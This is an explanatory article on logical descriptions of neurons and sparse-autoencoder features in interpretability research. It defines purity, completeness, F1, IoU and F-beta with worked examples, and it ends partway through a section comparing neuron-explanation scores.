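# Logical descriptions of neurons and features, and purity and completeness as measures of explanation

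## What is a logical description of a set of inputs?

A logical description picks out a set of things by joining yes-or-no conditions with AND, OR and NOT. "Has four legs AND barks" is a logical description of dogs, though it misses three-legged dogs. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, write such descriptions for sets of a network's inputs, which may be images, sentences or words. The conditions may concern the network's internal units or things people have names for, such as water or verbs. Few descriptions are exact, and two numbers measure how accurate one is. Purity is the share of the inputs it picks out that belong to the intended set. Completeness is the share of the intended set that it picks out.

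### From activations to predicates

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and the number it produces for an input is its activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, "neuron" usually means one of the intermediate dimensions of a feed-forward block, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Such a neuron has a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a convolutional network, an older design for images, one neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. An "input" is therefore often a single token in its context or a single pixel, rather than a whole text or image.

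Logic uses true or false values, but an activation is a number like 0.3 or 7.1. A threshold converts one into the other. For example, "neuron 12 is above 2.0" is a predicate, a condition on one unit that each input either meets or doesn't.

The simplest threshold for deciding whether a neuron fires is zero. Many networks replace negative activations with zero, so a neuron's activation is either zero or positive, and the neuron fires when it is positive. Zero is less useful for a neuron that is slightly positive almost everywhere. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used zero for a language network, but for an image network they set each neuron's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its activations, over all pixels in the dataset, passed. Under that rule, every neuron fires on the same number of pixels, whatever it responds to.

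A threshold can also be fitted to a class. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, try one threshold *t* after another for a neuron and keep the one that maximises this sum:

(share of the class at or above *t*) + (share of all other inputs below *t*)

An invented dataset has 100 dog pictures and 900 others. Suppose that 95 dogs and 360 other pictures pass a threshold of 1.0. The sum is then 0.95 (dogs that pass) + 0.60 (others that don't) = 1.55. At 2.0, 80 dogs and 90 others pass, and the sum is 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70, so 2.0 is the better threshold by this measure. Geng and colleagues call this sum "purity", which can be confusing because purity ordinarily means the share of passing pictures that are dogs. At 2.0 that share is only 80 out of 170, or 47%, even though the sum is 1.70 out of a maximum of 2.

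### Formulas and the sets they cover

A formula joins predicates with AND, OR and NOT, and its length is the number of predicates it contains. The cover of a formula is the set of inputs for which it is true. The target set is the set of inputs the formula is meant to describe.

Each connective corresponds to a set operation. AND takes the intersection of two covers, OR takes their union, and NOT takes the complement, meaning everything in the dataset outside the cover. Suppose neuron 12 fires on 40 images out of 1,000 and neuron 30 fires on 60, with 25 images in common. Then "12 AND 30" covers 25 images, "12 OR 30" covers 75, and "12 AND NOT 30" covers 15. "NOT 12" covers 960, so a negation alone is a poor description of anything rare. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that searches for formulas commonly use only OR, AND and AND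 NOT. None of these can cover an input for which both joined parts are false.

Many methods write their formulas in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, which is an OR of ANDs. Each AND group is a clause. Geng and colleagues give a small example with four predicates and five inputs from one class. The first input makes all four predicates true. The next two make p1, p2 and p3 true and p4 false, and the last two make p1, p2 and p4 true and p3 false. Writing down each distinct pattern as a clause gives:

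(p1 AND p2 AND p3 AND p4) OR (p1 AND p2 AND p3 AND NOT p4) OR (p1 AND p2 AND NOT p3 AND p4)

That formula has length 12. A little rearranging yields one of length 6 with exactly the same cover:

(p1 AND p2 AND p3) OR (p1 AND p2 AND p4)

*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) describes each clause as a sufficient condition for membership. An input that satisfies one clause belongs to the set even if it fails all the others, and no single clause is necessary.

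This recipe works for any target set, even an arbitrary one. Joining the patterns that occur in the set with OR gives a DNF formula that covers all of it. But no formula can separate two inputs that have the same pattern. If a picture of a cat also makes p1, p2 and p3 true and p4 false, then every formula over these four predicates that covers the second dog also covers the cat. Separating them requires another predicate or a different threshold.

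### Two directions of description

The target set can be a class, with predicates about neurons. This requires inputs with class labels and the network's activations on them, but no prior knowledge of what any neuron responds to. Without that knowledge, though, the result is hard to read. The description "neuron 12 is above 2.0 AND neuron 30 is above 0.7" may pick out dogs very well, but a person reading it would learn almost nothing about how it does so. Geng and colleagues therefore add a last step, which they call grounding, in which they look for a readable account of each predicate.

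The target set can also be the inputs on which one neuron fires, described with predicates about named concepts. A named concept is a human label, such as "water", together with data showing which inputs it applies to. For example, Mu and Andreas's compositional explanations method produced the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one neuron in ResNet-18, a convolutional image network.

Finding a logical description of a neuron requires inputs labeled with concepts, but not with classes. The neuron's activations are recorded on these inputs, called the probing dataset, which need not be the data the network was trained on. For images, Mu and Andreas used existing annotations that mark, pixel by pixel, where each of 1,105 concepts appears. Text took less work to label. They took 10,000 sentence pairs, used a program to tag the parts of speech, and added the 2,000 most common words as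 concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) introduces a method for images in which the user names the concepts and the method generates their outlines, so the dataset doesn't have to supply them.

A neuron can help describe a concept even when the concept doesn't fully describe the neuron. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. In their illustration, every picture of a tiger activates neurons 1, 2 and 4, but neuron 4 also fires on cars. Neuron 4 is therefore useful for describing tigers, but describing neuron 4 as "tigers" would leave out the cars.

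They also measured the mismatch, using clusters of artificial data points as concepts. For each cluster, they selected the combination of units that matched it best, then checked which cluster best described that combination. Some clusters were hard to isolate because the units that fired on the whole cluster also fired together on the whole of another. For those, the best description was a cluster other than the original in at least 80% of cases. For clusters that sat inside another's region without enclosing any themselves, this happened in under 5% of cases.

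### Why one neuron with one label is often not enough

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things, so the simplest description, one concept per neuron, often doesn't fit them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons of their image network by hand and judged that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Giving a neuron a single label can hide its polysemanticity. Earlier work had marked one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", or having one meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorted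 the texts that activate this neuron most into clusters, which concerned topics as different as quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Bricken and colleagues use a toy example to show that a neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition. Their network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and its inputs contain one of four equally common features, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the network gets that word right and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the network always guesses between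 two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, even though it makes the neuron harder to label.

An odd-looking OR may mean that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, or only that the vocabulary lacks a predicate for what its inputs have in common. One of Mu and Andreas's explanations is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the probing dataset had no label for those. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat polysemanticity as relative to the human vocabulary, since a neuron's firing set is a concept of its own whether or not people have a word for it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that apparent polysemanticity is always real. Of the neurons in GPT-2 that detect a particular word, 67.3% did not distinguish between its senses. Such a neuron might fire for both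 the bank of a river and the bank that holds savings, and a measure of polysemanticity would flag it, though "the word is *bank*" describes it well.

Concepts also spread over several units. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, compare this to the way a computer stores a letter such as "q" as eight bits, none of which represents the letter by itself. Days of the week in language models seem to be a milder case, and one that AND describes well. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) found a core set of neurons for the idea of a day, further neurons for weekday or weekend, and others for the individual days.

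An OR of ANDs suits other arrangements less well. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) traced the choice of a vowel-initial word after "an" in the language model Llama-3.1-8B to six neurons in six layers. Switching off all six usually changed the model's prediction a great deal, while switching off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers changed it little. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, and Shilov and colleagues liken the group to redundant voting. Voting is awkward to write as an OR of ANDs. For example, the condition "at least four of these six neurons are active" takes 15 clauses of four predicates each, which gives a formula of length 60.

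Logical descriptions can also use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to represent another network's activations as a combination of a few active units, called features. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and feature activity, so most features stay at zero on any given input. "Feature 5 is above zero" can serve as a predicate in the same way as a statement about a neuron. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and one of the learned features responded to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers disagree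 about whether features are a better unit than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed no more neurons than SAE features to account for how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They also object that SAEs rebuild activations imperfectly and can split one concept over several features.

### Short formulas, and what a threshold throws away

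A long enough DNF formula can list every pattern in a target set, so a good fit means little unless the formula is short. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that added length can artificially raise the usual score for overlap between cover and target set. A higher limit on length adds candidate formulas and removes none, so the best score on the data at hand cannot fall, and some of the new candidates will fit by luck.

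The number of candidate formulas also grows rapidly with length. By La Rosa and Gilpin's way of counting, 1,105 concepts and three connectives allow about 3.7 million formulas of length two and about 12 billion of length three. Longer formulas are harder for people to read. But a formula can also be too short to describe a neuron well. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one predicate, the best label for one image neuron was "bullring". With ten, the formula listed courts, pitches and stadiums of many kinds, making it clear that the neuron responds to sports fields in general.

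Thresholding loses information before any formula is chosen. An activation just above the threshold is treated the same as one ten times higher, and everything below the threshold is treated as zero. With the top-0.5% rule, this can distort a description badly. Suppose a neuron responds to sky, which fills 10% of all pixels. The rule keeps only the 0.5% of pixels with the strongest activations, so "sky" covers twenty times as many pixels as the target set and looks like a poor description, even though the neuron does detect sky.

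The discarded activations can also carry information. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into several ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate formula for each. In a related test, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) masked one range at a time to see how far the network's predictions shifted. The results suggested that networks use weak activations as well as strong ones. In Reing and colleagues' experiments, however, every on-off pattern across a layer corresponded to just one set of underlying activations, so the patterns lost no information. They are unsure how widely this holds.

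## What do purity and completeness measure?

Purity and completeness have the same numerator: the number of inputs that a formula's cover and its target set have in common. Write F for the cover, T for the target set and F ∩ T for the inputs in both, with vertical bars for the number of inputs in a set. Then:

purity = |F ∩ T| / |F|

completeness = |F ∩ T| / |T|

Purity falls when the formula covers inputs that don't belong, and completeness falls when it misses inputs that do. A perfect score on either measure alone is trivial to get, since a formula true of every input has completeness 1 and a formula that covers only one dog has purity 1.

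Astronomers use the terms purity and completeness when they pick out one kind of object from a survey of the sky. *PRODIGY* (2026), on finding the ancestors of today's galaxy clusters, uses the same two formulas, with candidate members as the cover and true members as the target set. If there are no candidates, purity would be 0 / 0, so *PRODIGY* sets both measures to 0. *Euclid* (2023), on spotting asteroid streaks in simulated telescope images, equates purity with precision and completeness with recall, which are the machine-learning terms. Most interpretability papers use the machine-learning terms.

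### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show dogs. Neuron A fires on 150 images, 80 of which show dogs. Neuron B fires on 120 (60 dogs) and neuron C on 200 (5 dogs). A and B fire together on 60 images (55 dogs), A and C on 55 (3 dogs), and B and C on 30 (2 dogs). All three fire on 4 images, one of which shows a dog.

| Formula | Images covered | Dogs covered | Purity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
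| A | 150 | 80 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| B | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A AND B | 60 | 55 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| A OR B | 210 | 85 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| A AND NOT C | 95 | 77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| (A OR B) AND NOT C | 129 | 81 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

A OR B covers 150 + 120 − 60 = 210 images. C fires on 55 + 30 − 4 = 81 of those, so excluding C leaves 129. Among the dog images, A OR B covers 80 + 60 − 55 = 85, and C fires on 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 of those, so excluding C leaves 81.

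Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a formula classifies correctly, doesn't show most of these differences. Neuron B classifies 60 dogs and 840 other images correctly, so its accuracy is 0.90. A formula that covers nothing also has an accuracy of 0.90, because 900 of the images show no dog. Purity and completeness exclude inputs outside both the cover and the target set, so many easy negatives can't inflate them.

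The two measures also give the size of the target set, since |T| = |F| × purity / completeness. *Reliable Photometric Membership (RPM) of Galaxies in Clusters* (2020) recommends this identity for estimating how many galaxies a cluster contains from the number a classifier selects. For neuron A, the identity gives 150 × (80/150) / 0.80 = 100 dogs.

### How AND, OR and NOT change the two measures

Adding a condition with AND can never raise completeness. Every input that makes "F AND G" true also makes F true, so the new cover lies inside the old one. Its overlap with the target set can only shrink or stay the same, while the denominator, |T|, is fixed. The same is true of AND NOT, which adds the condition that G is false. Adding a condition with OR can never lower completeness, because the new cover contains the old one. Negating a description with NOT changes its completeness from *c* to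 1 − *c*, because each member of the target set lies either in the cover or in its complement.

Adding a condition with AND can raise or lower purity. The old purity is the average of the purity of the inputs that AND removes and the purity of those that remain, weighted by size. So purity rises exactly when the removed inputs are less pure than the old cover. Excluding C from A removes 55 images, only 3 of which are dogs, and raises purity from 0.53 to 0.81. "A AND C" keeps only those 55 images, so its purity is 0.05.

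Similarly, OR raises purity when the inputs it adds are purer than the old cover. Joining B to A with OR adds 60 images, 5 of them of dogs, so A's purity drops. Joining A to C adds 95 images, 77 of them of dogs, which raises C's purity from about 0.03 to 0.28.

A OR B is less pure than either neuron because the two neurons fire on mostly the same dog images but mostly different images without dogs. A fires on 70 images without dogs and B on 60, with only 5 in common, so the union contains 125 of them, but it contains only 5 more dog images than A alone. If A and B had no images in common, the purity of the union would lie between theirs, at 140 dog images out of 270, or 0.52.

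The same trade-off appears in trained SAEs. Zhang and colleagues ranked the units of each SAE by how well they matched a class, then joined the best ones with AND, one at a time, and tracked a score that combines purity and completeness. Each added unit could exclude inputs outside the class, but it could also exclude members of the class. When few units were active per input, adding units typically lowered the score, since different units may cover different parts of a class. At intermediate sparsity, the score rose at first and then fell. When many units were active per input, it rose slowly, because broad units that fire together exclude few inputs.

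Purity and completeness do not trade off when AND joins only neurons that fire on every member of the class. Adding another such neuron removes only non-members, so completeness stays at 1 and purity cannot fall. Joining all such neurons therefore gives the highest purity that AND alone can reach without excluding any member of the class.

### Formulas that no other formula beats

One formula beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The formulas that no other formula beats form the Pareto frontier. In the table, (A OR B) AND NOT C beats A, with 0.63 and 0.81 against 0.53 and 0.80, and A beats B, so neither A nor B is on the frontier. The four formulas on it, in order of rising completeness and falling purity, are A AND B, A AND NOT C, (A OR B) AND NOT C, and A OR B.

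Some gains in completeness add many more mistakes than others. Moving from A AND B to A AND NOT C adds 22 dogs and 13 mistakes. The last move, to A OR B, adds 4 dogs and 77 mistakes. Someone who wants a sample with few mistakes would probably choose A AND B, while someone who has to find as many dogs as possible might accept A OR B.

A frontier depends on which formulas are compared, and the table leaves some out. Three neurons have eight on-off patterns, and no formula can separate images with the same pattern, so formulas can cover only 2⁸ = 256 different sets of images. None of the 256 beats any of these four formulas, though some are also on the frontier. For example, A AND B AND NOT C covers 56 images, 54 of them dogs, for a purity of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.54.

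The patterns also limit completeness. Fourteen dog images activate none of the three neurons, and 657 images without dogs have the same pattern. Any formula with a completeness above 0.86 has to cover all 671 images.

### Why purity falls when the target is rare

Dogs make up 10% of the images in the example. If only 10 images in 1,000 showed dogs, and A still fired on 80% of dogs and 7.8% of other images (70 out of the original 900), it would fire on 8 dogs and 77 other images. Completeness would still be 0.80, but purity would fall from 0.53 to 8/85, or about 0.09, because dogs are rarer.

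In general, let *c* be the completeness of a formula, *f* the share of non-members that it covers, and *b* the base rate. Then:

purity = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

It can be easier to see what the base rate does by looking at odds, meaning the number of members in the cover for each non-member:

purity / (1 − purity) = (*c* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*))

The second factor is the same for every formula, so changing the base rate changes every formula's purity but not which of two formulas is purer, as long as *c* and *f* stay the same. With 10 dogs per 1,000 images, the purity of A AND B falls from 0.92 to 0.50 and that of A AND NOT C falls from 0.81 to 0.28, but the frontier contains the same formulas.

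A low base rate lowers purity through false positives. Adding 9,000 images that show no dogs and activate none of the three neurons would also lower the base rate to 1%, but every purity in the table would stay the same because *f* would shrink too.

Astronomers face this problem when they look for quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, among far more common objects. In *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026), a classifier with completeness fixed at 0.90 wrongly accepts 0.11% of objects that are not quasars. Its purity is 0.995 in the original mix of objects, 0.977 if quasars make up 5% of the objects, and 0.962 if they make up 3%.

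Purity falls much more steeply when the target is even rarer. In *Quasar and galaxy classification in Gaia Data Release 2*, Bailer-Jones, Fouesneau and Andrae (2019) trained a classifier on equal numbers of stars and quasars, and fewer galaxies. They expected quasars to be 500 times rarer than stars in the real catalogue, and galaxies 7,500 times rarer. After accounting for this, they predicted a purity of 0.43 and a completeness of 0.58 for quasars, and a purity of 0.28 and a completeness of 0.72 for galaxies. They warn that ignoring the rarity would have made these predictions far too optimistic.

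A probing dataset with equal numbers of images per class carries the same risk. A formula for dogs will be less pure in ordinary use than its score suggests if dogs are rarer there than in the dataset. Completeness doesn't depend on the base rate, but it can still change if the dogs in ordinary use look different from those in the dataset. Changing the pool of inputs made a large difference in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on the language model Gemma-2-2B. A rule describing where a unit associated with the letter "b" fires scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1, a combination of purity and completeness, was only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

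### Describing a neuron instead of a class

Swapping the cover and the target set also swaps purity and completeness, because |F ∩ T| / |F| becomes |F ∩ T| / |T|. In the example, 53% of the images that activate neuron A show dogs. This figure is both the purity of "neuron A fires" as a description of dogs and the completeness of "dog" as a description of neuron A. The purity of "dog" as a description of the neuron is 0.80. Readers therefore need to know which set was the target to interpret a precision or recall reported in a paper.

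Researchers often check a neuron's label by showing people the inputs that activate the neuron most and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this method measures only completeness, though it is easy to mistake for a test of purity. It checks whether the label fits inputs on which the neuron fires, and leaves out inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

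They illustrate the danger with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet", which has a purity and a completeness of 1. "Animal" is too broad, but its completeness is also 1, so the error shows only in its purity of 0.5. "Dog" has a purity of 1, and only its completeness of 0.67 reveals that it is too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure of a label's quality. Both start with the correct or best-fitting concept for a neuron. The first deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes it too narrow. The second adds labels to random inputs until the concept is twice as large, which makes it too broad. A useful measure should drop in both tests. On real neurons from vision and language models, completeness dropped for 98.7% of neurons after the deletions but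 for none after the additions. Purity dropped for 99.8% after the additions but for only 45.7% after the deletions. A random half of a concept is, on average, as pure as the whole, so purity cannot reliably detect the deletions.

The random changes are artificial, but they imitate common errors. A label is pure but incomplete if it names only one of several unrelated things a neuron responds to. For a neuron that fires only on flying birds, the label "bird" is complete but impure. EleutherAI, a research group that writes text explanations for SAE features, therefore treats an explanation as a classifier that needs both high precision and high recall. In one of its examples, a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" would be complete but impure, while "*stop* after *don't*" would be pure but incomplete.

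Some papers avoid the ambiguity by using different names for the two measures. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, "activation coverage" is the share of a neuron's activations that fall inside the labelled regions, and "detection accuracy" is the share of the labelled regions that the neuron detects. If the neuron's firing is the target, activation coverage is completeness and detection accuracy is purity.

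### Other meanings of "purity"

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use "purity" for a measure that averages over many thresholds. They treat a neuron or SAE feature as a detector of whatever its description names. A language model rates texts by how clearly they express that concept, and texts with an intermediate rating drop out. The remaining texts are then put in order of activation, strongest first, and the threshold moves down the list. With *p* for precision and *r* for recall at threshold *j*, the score is the average precision:

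FADE purity = Σ (*r*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ₋₁) × *p*ⱼ

Suppose the five texts in a list are, in order, concept, concept, other, concept, other. Recall rises by a third at positions 1, 2 and 4, where precision is 1, 1 and 0.75. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.92. Precision at any single threshold is ordinary purity, with the concept as the target set. Like purity, the average depends on the mix of texts, and Puri and colleagues choose their texts partly from those with the strongest activations.

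FADE has three other measures. Clarity compares the feature's activations on texts that a language model writes to fit the description with its activations on random natural texts. If *q* is the chance that a fitting text activates the feature more than a random one does, clarity is |2*q* − 1|. Responsiveness uses the same formula to compare the rated natural texts that express the concept with those that don't. Faithfulness tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept. If the concept appears in a share *R*₀ of outputs with the feature switched off, and *R* is the largest share under any of the changes tested, faithfulness is (*R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀), or 0 if there is no increase.

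The measures can disagree. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high, while clarity was low because texts written about belts didn't activate the feature. Puri and colleagues also examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that did well on an older score, which measures how well a language model can predict activations from the description. The top 10% on that score were only slightly better than the whole sample in clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse in purity.

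*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a definition closer to the ordinary one. Its "Purity@k" is the precision among the *k* image patches that activate a feature most, with *k* = 16. A feature could score 1 and still miss nearly every other patch that shows the concept.

In the study of clusters, "purity" has an older meaning, with no target set chosen in advance. Each cluster counts as correct for whichever class is most common in it:

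cluster purity = (sum over clusters of the size of the largest class in each) / (number of items)

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) applied cluster purity to a classifier of bird images. They attached small networks that summarised the evidence for each species in five units. Five people then sorted maps of where these units responded into groups such as "eye" or "wing". With the human groups as clusters and the units as classes, average purity ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across 12 species. With the units as clusters and the human groups as classes, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.77, so a unit was more likely to be split among several human concepts than a concept among several units. Putting every item in its own cluster gives a perfect purity score, a weakness that completeness would expose.

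*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) applies a similar idea to the strength of activations. It computes a neuron's mean absolute activity in each group of inputs and defines purity as the largest mean divided by the sum of the means. A neuron with means of 6, 3 and 1 in three groups has a purity of 0.6, regardless of how many inputs each group contains. Neither this measure nor the sum that Geng and colleagues call purity when they choose thresholds uses the base rate.

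For graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as points joined by lines, "purity" can be a distance. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) clusters the points by their activations, treats each cluster as a concept, and represents each point by the part of the graph around it. Purity is the graph edit distance between these parts, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into another. Zero is the best value, and a higher number means a less pure concept.

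Jürß, Magister and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody Needs a Little HELP*, object that two chemical groups one edit apart may have very different effects, while carbon chains of different lengths may mean much the same thing. They instead propose "conformity", the share of a concept's subgraphs whose type makes up at least 10% of the concept. If 60 of 100 subgraphs have one shape, 30 have another and the last 10 are all different, conformity is 0.90.

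### Other meanings of "completeness"

Magister and colleagues also report "completeness", but they use the word for the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the final label from the concepts alone. This usage goes back to *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which trains a small network on the concept scores and measures how much accuracy it can recover. Completeness in this sense measures whether a whole collection of concepts contains enough information for the task, rather than how much of one target set a formula covers. The two measures can differ widely. In the dog example, a classifier that never answers "dog" has an accuracy of 0.90 but covers no dogs. A high score also doesn't mean that people can understand the concepts, as the 2019 paper cautions.

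In *InversionView* (2024), "completeness" is closer to coverage of a target set, which is the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation as a given input. The method trains a decoder to generate members of this set so that a person can see what they have in common. Every generated input should belong to the set (correctness), and every member of the set should have a reasonable chance of being generated (completeness). In a check on three-digit addition, where every input could be listed, all the members did have a reasonable chance. Without completeness, a person could be misled about what the activation encodes. For example, if a neuron fired equally for sums of 300 and 500 but the decoder generated only inputs that sum to 300, the neuron would appear to identify the sum exactly.

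## How can purity and completeness be combined in one score?

In the dog example, the four formulas on the frontier trade off purity against completeness. A person can look at four formulas and pick one, but a search program that compares thousands needs a single number to rank them by.

### F1 and intersection over union

The obvious choice is the ordinary average, but it is too kind to useless formulas. A formula that is true of every image has a purity of 0.10 and a completeness of 1, for an average of 0.55. Neuron B, with 0.50 and 0.60, gets the same 0.55. F1 uses the harmonic mean instead, which stays closer to the smaller of the two numbers:

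F1 = 2 / (1/purity + 1/completeness) = 2|F ∩ T| / (|F| + |T|)

Neuron B still scores 0.55, but the formula that is true of every image drops to 0.18. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) explains the second expression as the overlap of the two sets divided by their average size. Other averages also lower the score when purity and completeness are far apart. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, mention the geometric mean and consider the usual preference for the harmonic mean arbitrary. They also show that an F1 score is hard to judge without the base rate. If half of the images showed dogs, the formula that is true of every image would score 0.67.

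Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the size of the union, |F| + |T| − |F ∩ T|. Dividing top and bottom by the overlap gives IoU in terms of the two measures:

IoU = 1 / (1/purity + 1/completeness − 1)

The two reciprocals add up to 2/F1, so:

IoU = 1 / (2/F1 − 1) = F1 / (2 − F1)

IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so neuron A, with an F1 of 0.64, has an IoU of 0.64/1.36 = 0.47. IoU rises whenever F1 rises, so the two scores always rank formulas in the same order. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) prefer IoU because it has a plain meaning. It is the share of inputs in either the cover or the target set that are in both.

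Average F1 and average IoU can rank methods differently. Suppose one method describes two neurons with F1 scores of 1 and 0, and another scores 0.6 on both. The second method has the higher average F1, at 0.6 against 0.5. But an F1 of 0.6 corresponds to an IoU of 0.43, so the first method has the higher average IoU, at 0.5 against 0.43. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) therefore treats maximising the expected value of each score as a separate problem.

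IoU is a common score in searches for formulas that describe neurons, including the one by La Rosa and Gilpin. In the dog example, no formula over the three neurons scores higher than A AND NOT C, at 0.65. (A OR B) AND NOT C scores 0.55, A AND B scores 0.52 and A scores 0.47. Enlarging a cover adds the new dogs to the numerator and the new non-dogs to the denominator, so IoU rises only if the ratio of new dogs to new non-dogs is above the current IoU. Among the images that A AND NOT C leaves out, the group with the highest ratio is the one where all three neurons fire. It has one dog and three non-dogs, a ratio of 0.33, so adding it would lower the IoU.

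### Weighting one error more than the other

F1 treats purity and completeness alike. F-beta adds a parameter, β, that favours one of them:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × purity × completeness / (β² × purity + completeness)

When β = 1, this score is F1. A smaller β gives more weight to purity, and a larger β gives more weight to completeness. The measure goes back to a 1979 book by the information-retrieval researcher van Rijsbergen, who had in mind a user who cares β times as much about completeness as about purity. The formula weights a missed member β² times as heavily as a wrongly included input.

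| Formula | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.571 | 0.640 | 0.762 | 0.777 |
| B | 0.517 | 0.545 | 0.588 | 0.593 |
| A AND B | **0.809** | 0.688 | 0.573 | 0.563 |
| A OR B | 0.452 | 0.548 | 0.766 | **0.798** |
| A AND NOT C | 0.802 | **0.790** | 0.774 | 0.772 |
| (A OR B) AND NOT C | 0.657 | 0.707 | **0.787** | 0.796 |

A different description scores highest in each column. A AND B scores highest when β is below about 0.52, so at 0.5 it is only slightly ahead of A AND NOT C, which scores highest between about 0.52 and 2.4.

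β expresses a judgement about which error is worse, so the data can't determine which column is right. An astronomer who has to spend telescope time on every candidate loses more from a false candidate than from a missed one, and would choose a β below 1. A hospital that looks for possible cancers to follow up with a second test would choose a β above 1, because missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary test. Christen and colleagues warn that F-beta may be the wrong score even for the hospital, because it ignores how many healthy patients are correctly cleared.

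They have a deeper objection to F1. It equals a weighted average of the two measures, but the weights change from formula to formula:

F1 = *w* × completeness + (1 − *w*) × purity, where *w* = |T| / (|F| + |T|)

Completeness gets a weight of 100/160, or 0.63, for A AND B, which covers 60 images, but only 0.32 for A OR B, which covers 210. Christen and colleagues compare this changing weight to measuring with an elastic ruler. One remedy they suggest is an ordinary average with fixed weights, but equal weights bring back the tie between neuron B and the formula that is true of everything. Another is to compare only classifiers that select the same number of items. This is fair but makes a combined score unnecessary, because the classifier that selects more dogs is then better on both measures.

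Classifiers with very different results can also have the same F1. In an example where 300 of 1,000 items are members, one classifier finds 195 members and wrongly includes 12 other items, while another finds 280 and wrongly includes 148. The first has a purity of 0.94 and a completeness of 0.65, and the second has a purity of 0.65 and a completeness of 0.93, but both have an F1 of 0.77. Christen and colleagues therefore advise reporting purity and completeness alongside F1.

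### Which scores notice a wrong description?

Research on neurons uses many measures besides F1 and IoU. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues rewrote the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies in a common form. Each method compares two lists, one of how strongly the neuron responds and one of how well the label applies, with an entry for each whole input, pixel or token. The second list may come from existing annotations, human raters, a model's guesses or images generated to fit the label. They then compared 18 measures of how well the lists match. They treat the neuron's firing as the target and the label as the prediction, so their "precision" is purity and their "recall" is completeness.

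In the example of a neuron that fires only on pets, "dog" has perfect purity and "animal" has perfect completeness. Intersection over union (IoU) combines both measures, so only "pet" gets a perfect score. "Dog" scores 0.67, "animal" 0.50 and "cat" 0.33.

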